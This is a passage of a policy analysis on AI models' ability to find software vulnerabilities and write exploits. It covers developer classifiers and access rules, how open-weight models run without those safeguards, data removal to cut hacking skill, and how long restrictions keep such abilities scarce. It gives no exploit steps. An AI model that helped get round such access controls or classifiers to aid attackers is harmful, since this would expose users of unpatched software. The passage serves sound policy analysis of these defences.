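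Those two cases are reassuring about flaws that defenders report, but they don't measure what attackers find. An attacker who discovers a useful flaw with a public model has good reason to keep it secret, and a defender who later notices the attack usually won't know how the attacker found the flaw.

The danger also grows as models find flaws that others miss. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 81.3 percent. Pogorelec reports that an unnamed security firm told Anthropic every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

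Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block this kind of discovery. If Fable 5.2 keeps the looser rule for source code, anyone can now use the same underlying model to look for such flaws. Defenders may still benefit more than attackers, but Anthropic originally allowed bug finding because other models could find the same flaws anyway, and that is no longer true of all of them.

### How long the rules can work

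All these rules depend on the developer controlling access to the model. People who download an open-weight model can run it themselves, without the developer's access checks or server-side classifiers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates how far such models trailed the best closed ones in October.

A developer can still try to limit an open-weight model's abilities before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement:

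(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

The model failed 19 percent of the time instead of 9.5 percent, but still succeeded on most of the test. General programming skill probably explains much of its remaining success, and a developer can't remove that without making the model useless for ordinary work. The overall score doesn't show whether the removal affected exploit writing more than bug finding.

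Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months gives a rough idea of how long access rules can keep an ability scarce. That period would end in October or November 2026 for Mythos Preview, which launched in April, and in March or April 2027 for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The estimate for Mythos Preview fits the 6 to 12 months that Cheng and colleagues forecast in May.

The delay could be longer for exploit writing than for cybersecurity as a whole. In the spring tests, open-weight models wrote almost no working exploits, although small ones could already recognize some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to promote Mythos Preview. The current rules are therefore strictest at the stage where open models were furthest behind. But Anthropic's models improved abruptly at writing exploits in spring 2026, so open models could also catch up suddenly.

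A delay of six or seven months helps defenders only if they fix flaws in that time, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May still appeared unpatched in November. Restricting each new model gives approved defenders another head start, but the exploits everyone else can write will also keep improving.

Anthropic's original test for bug finding was whether other widely available models could do the same work. The same test for exploit writing would support lifting the block on a given level of ability once open models reach it, because the block would then mostly inconvenience defenders. The block might still hinder attackers who can't run a large model themselves, but the NCSC's November report suggests this benefit would be small, since many attackers were already using cheap open models with ready-made agent software.
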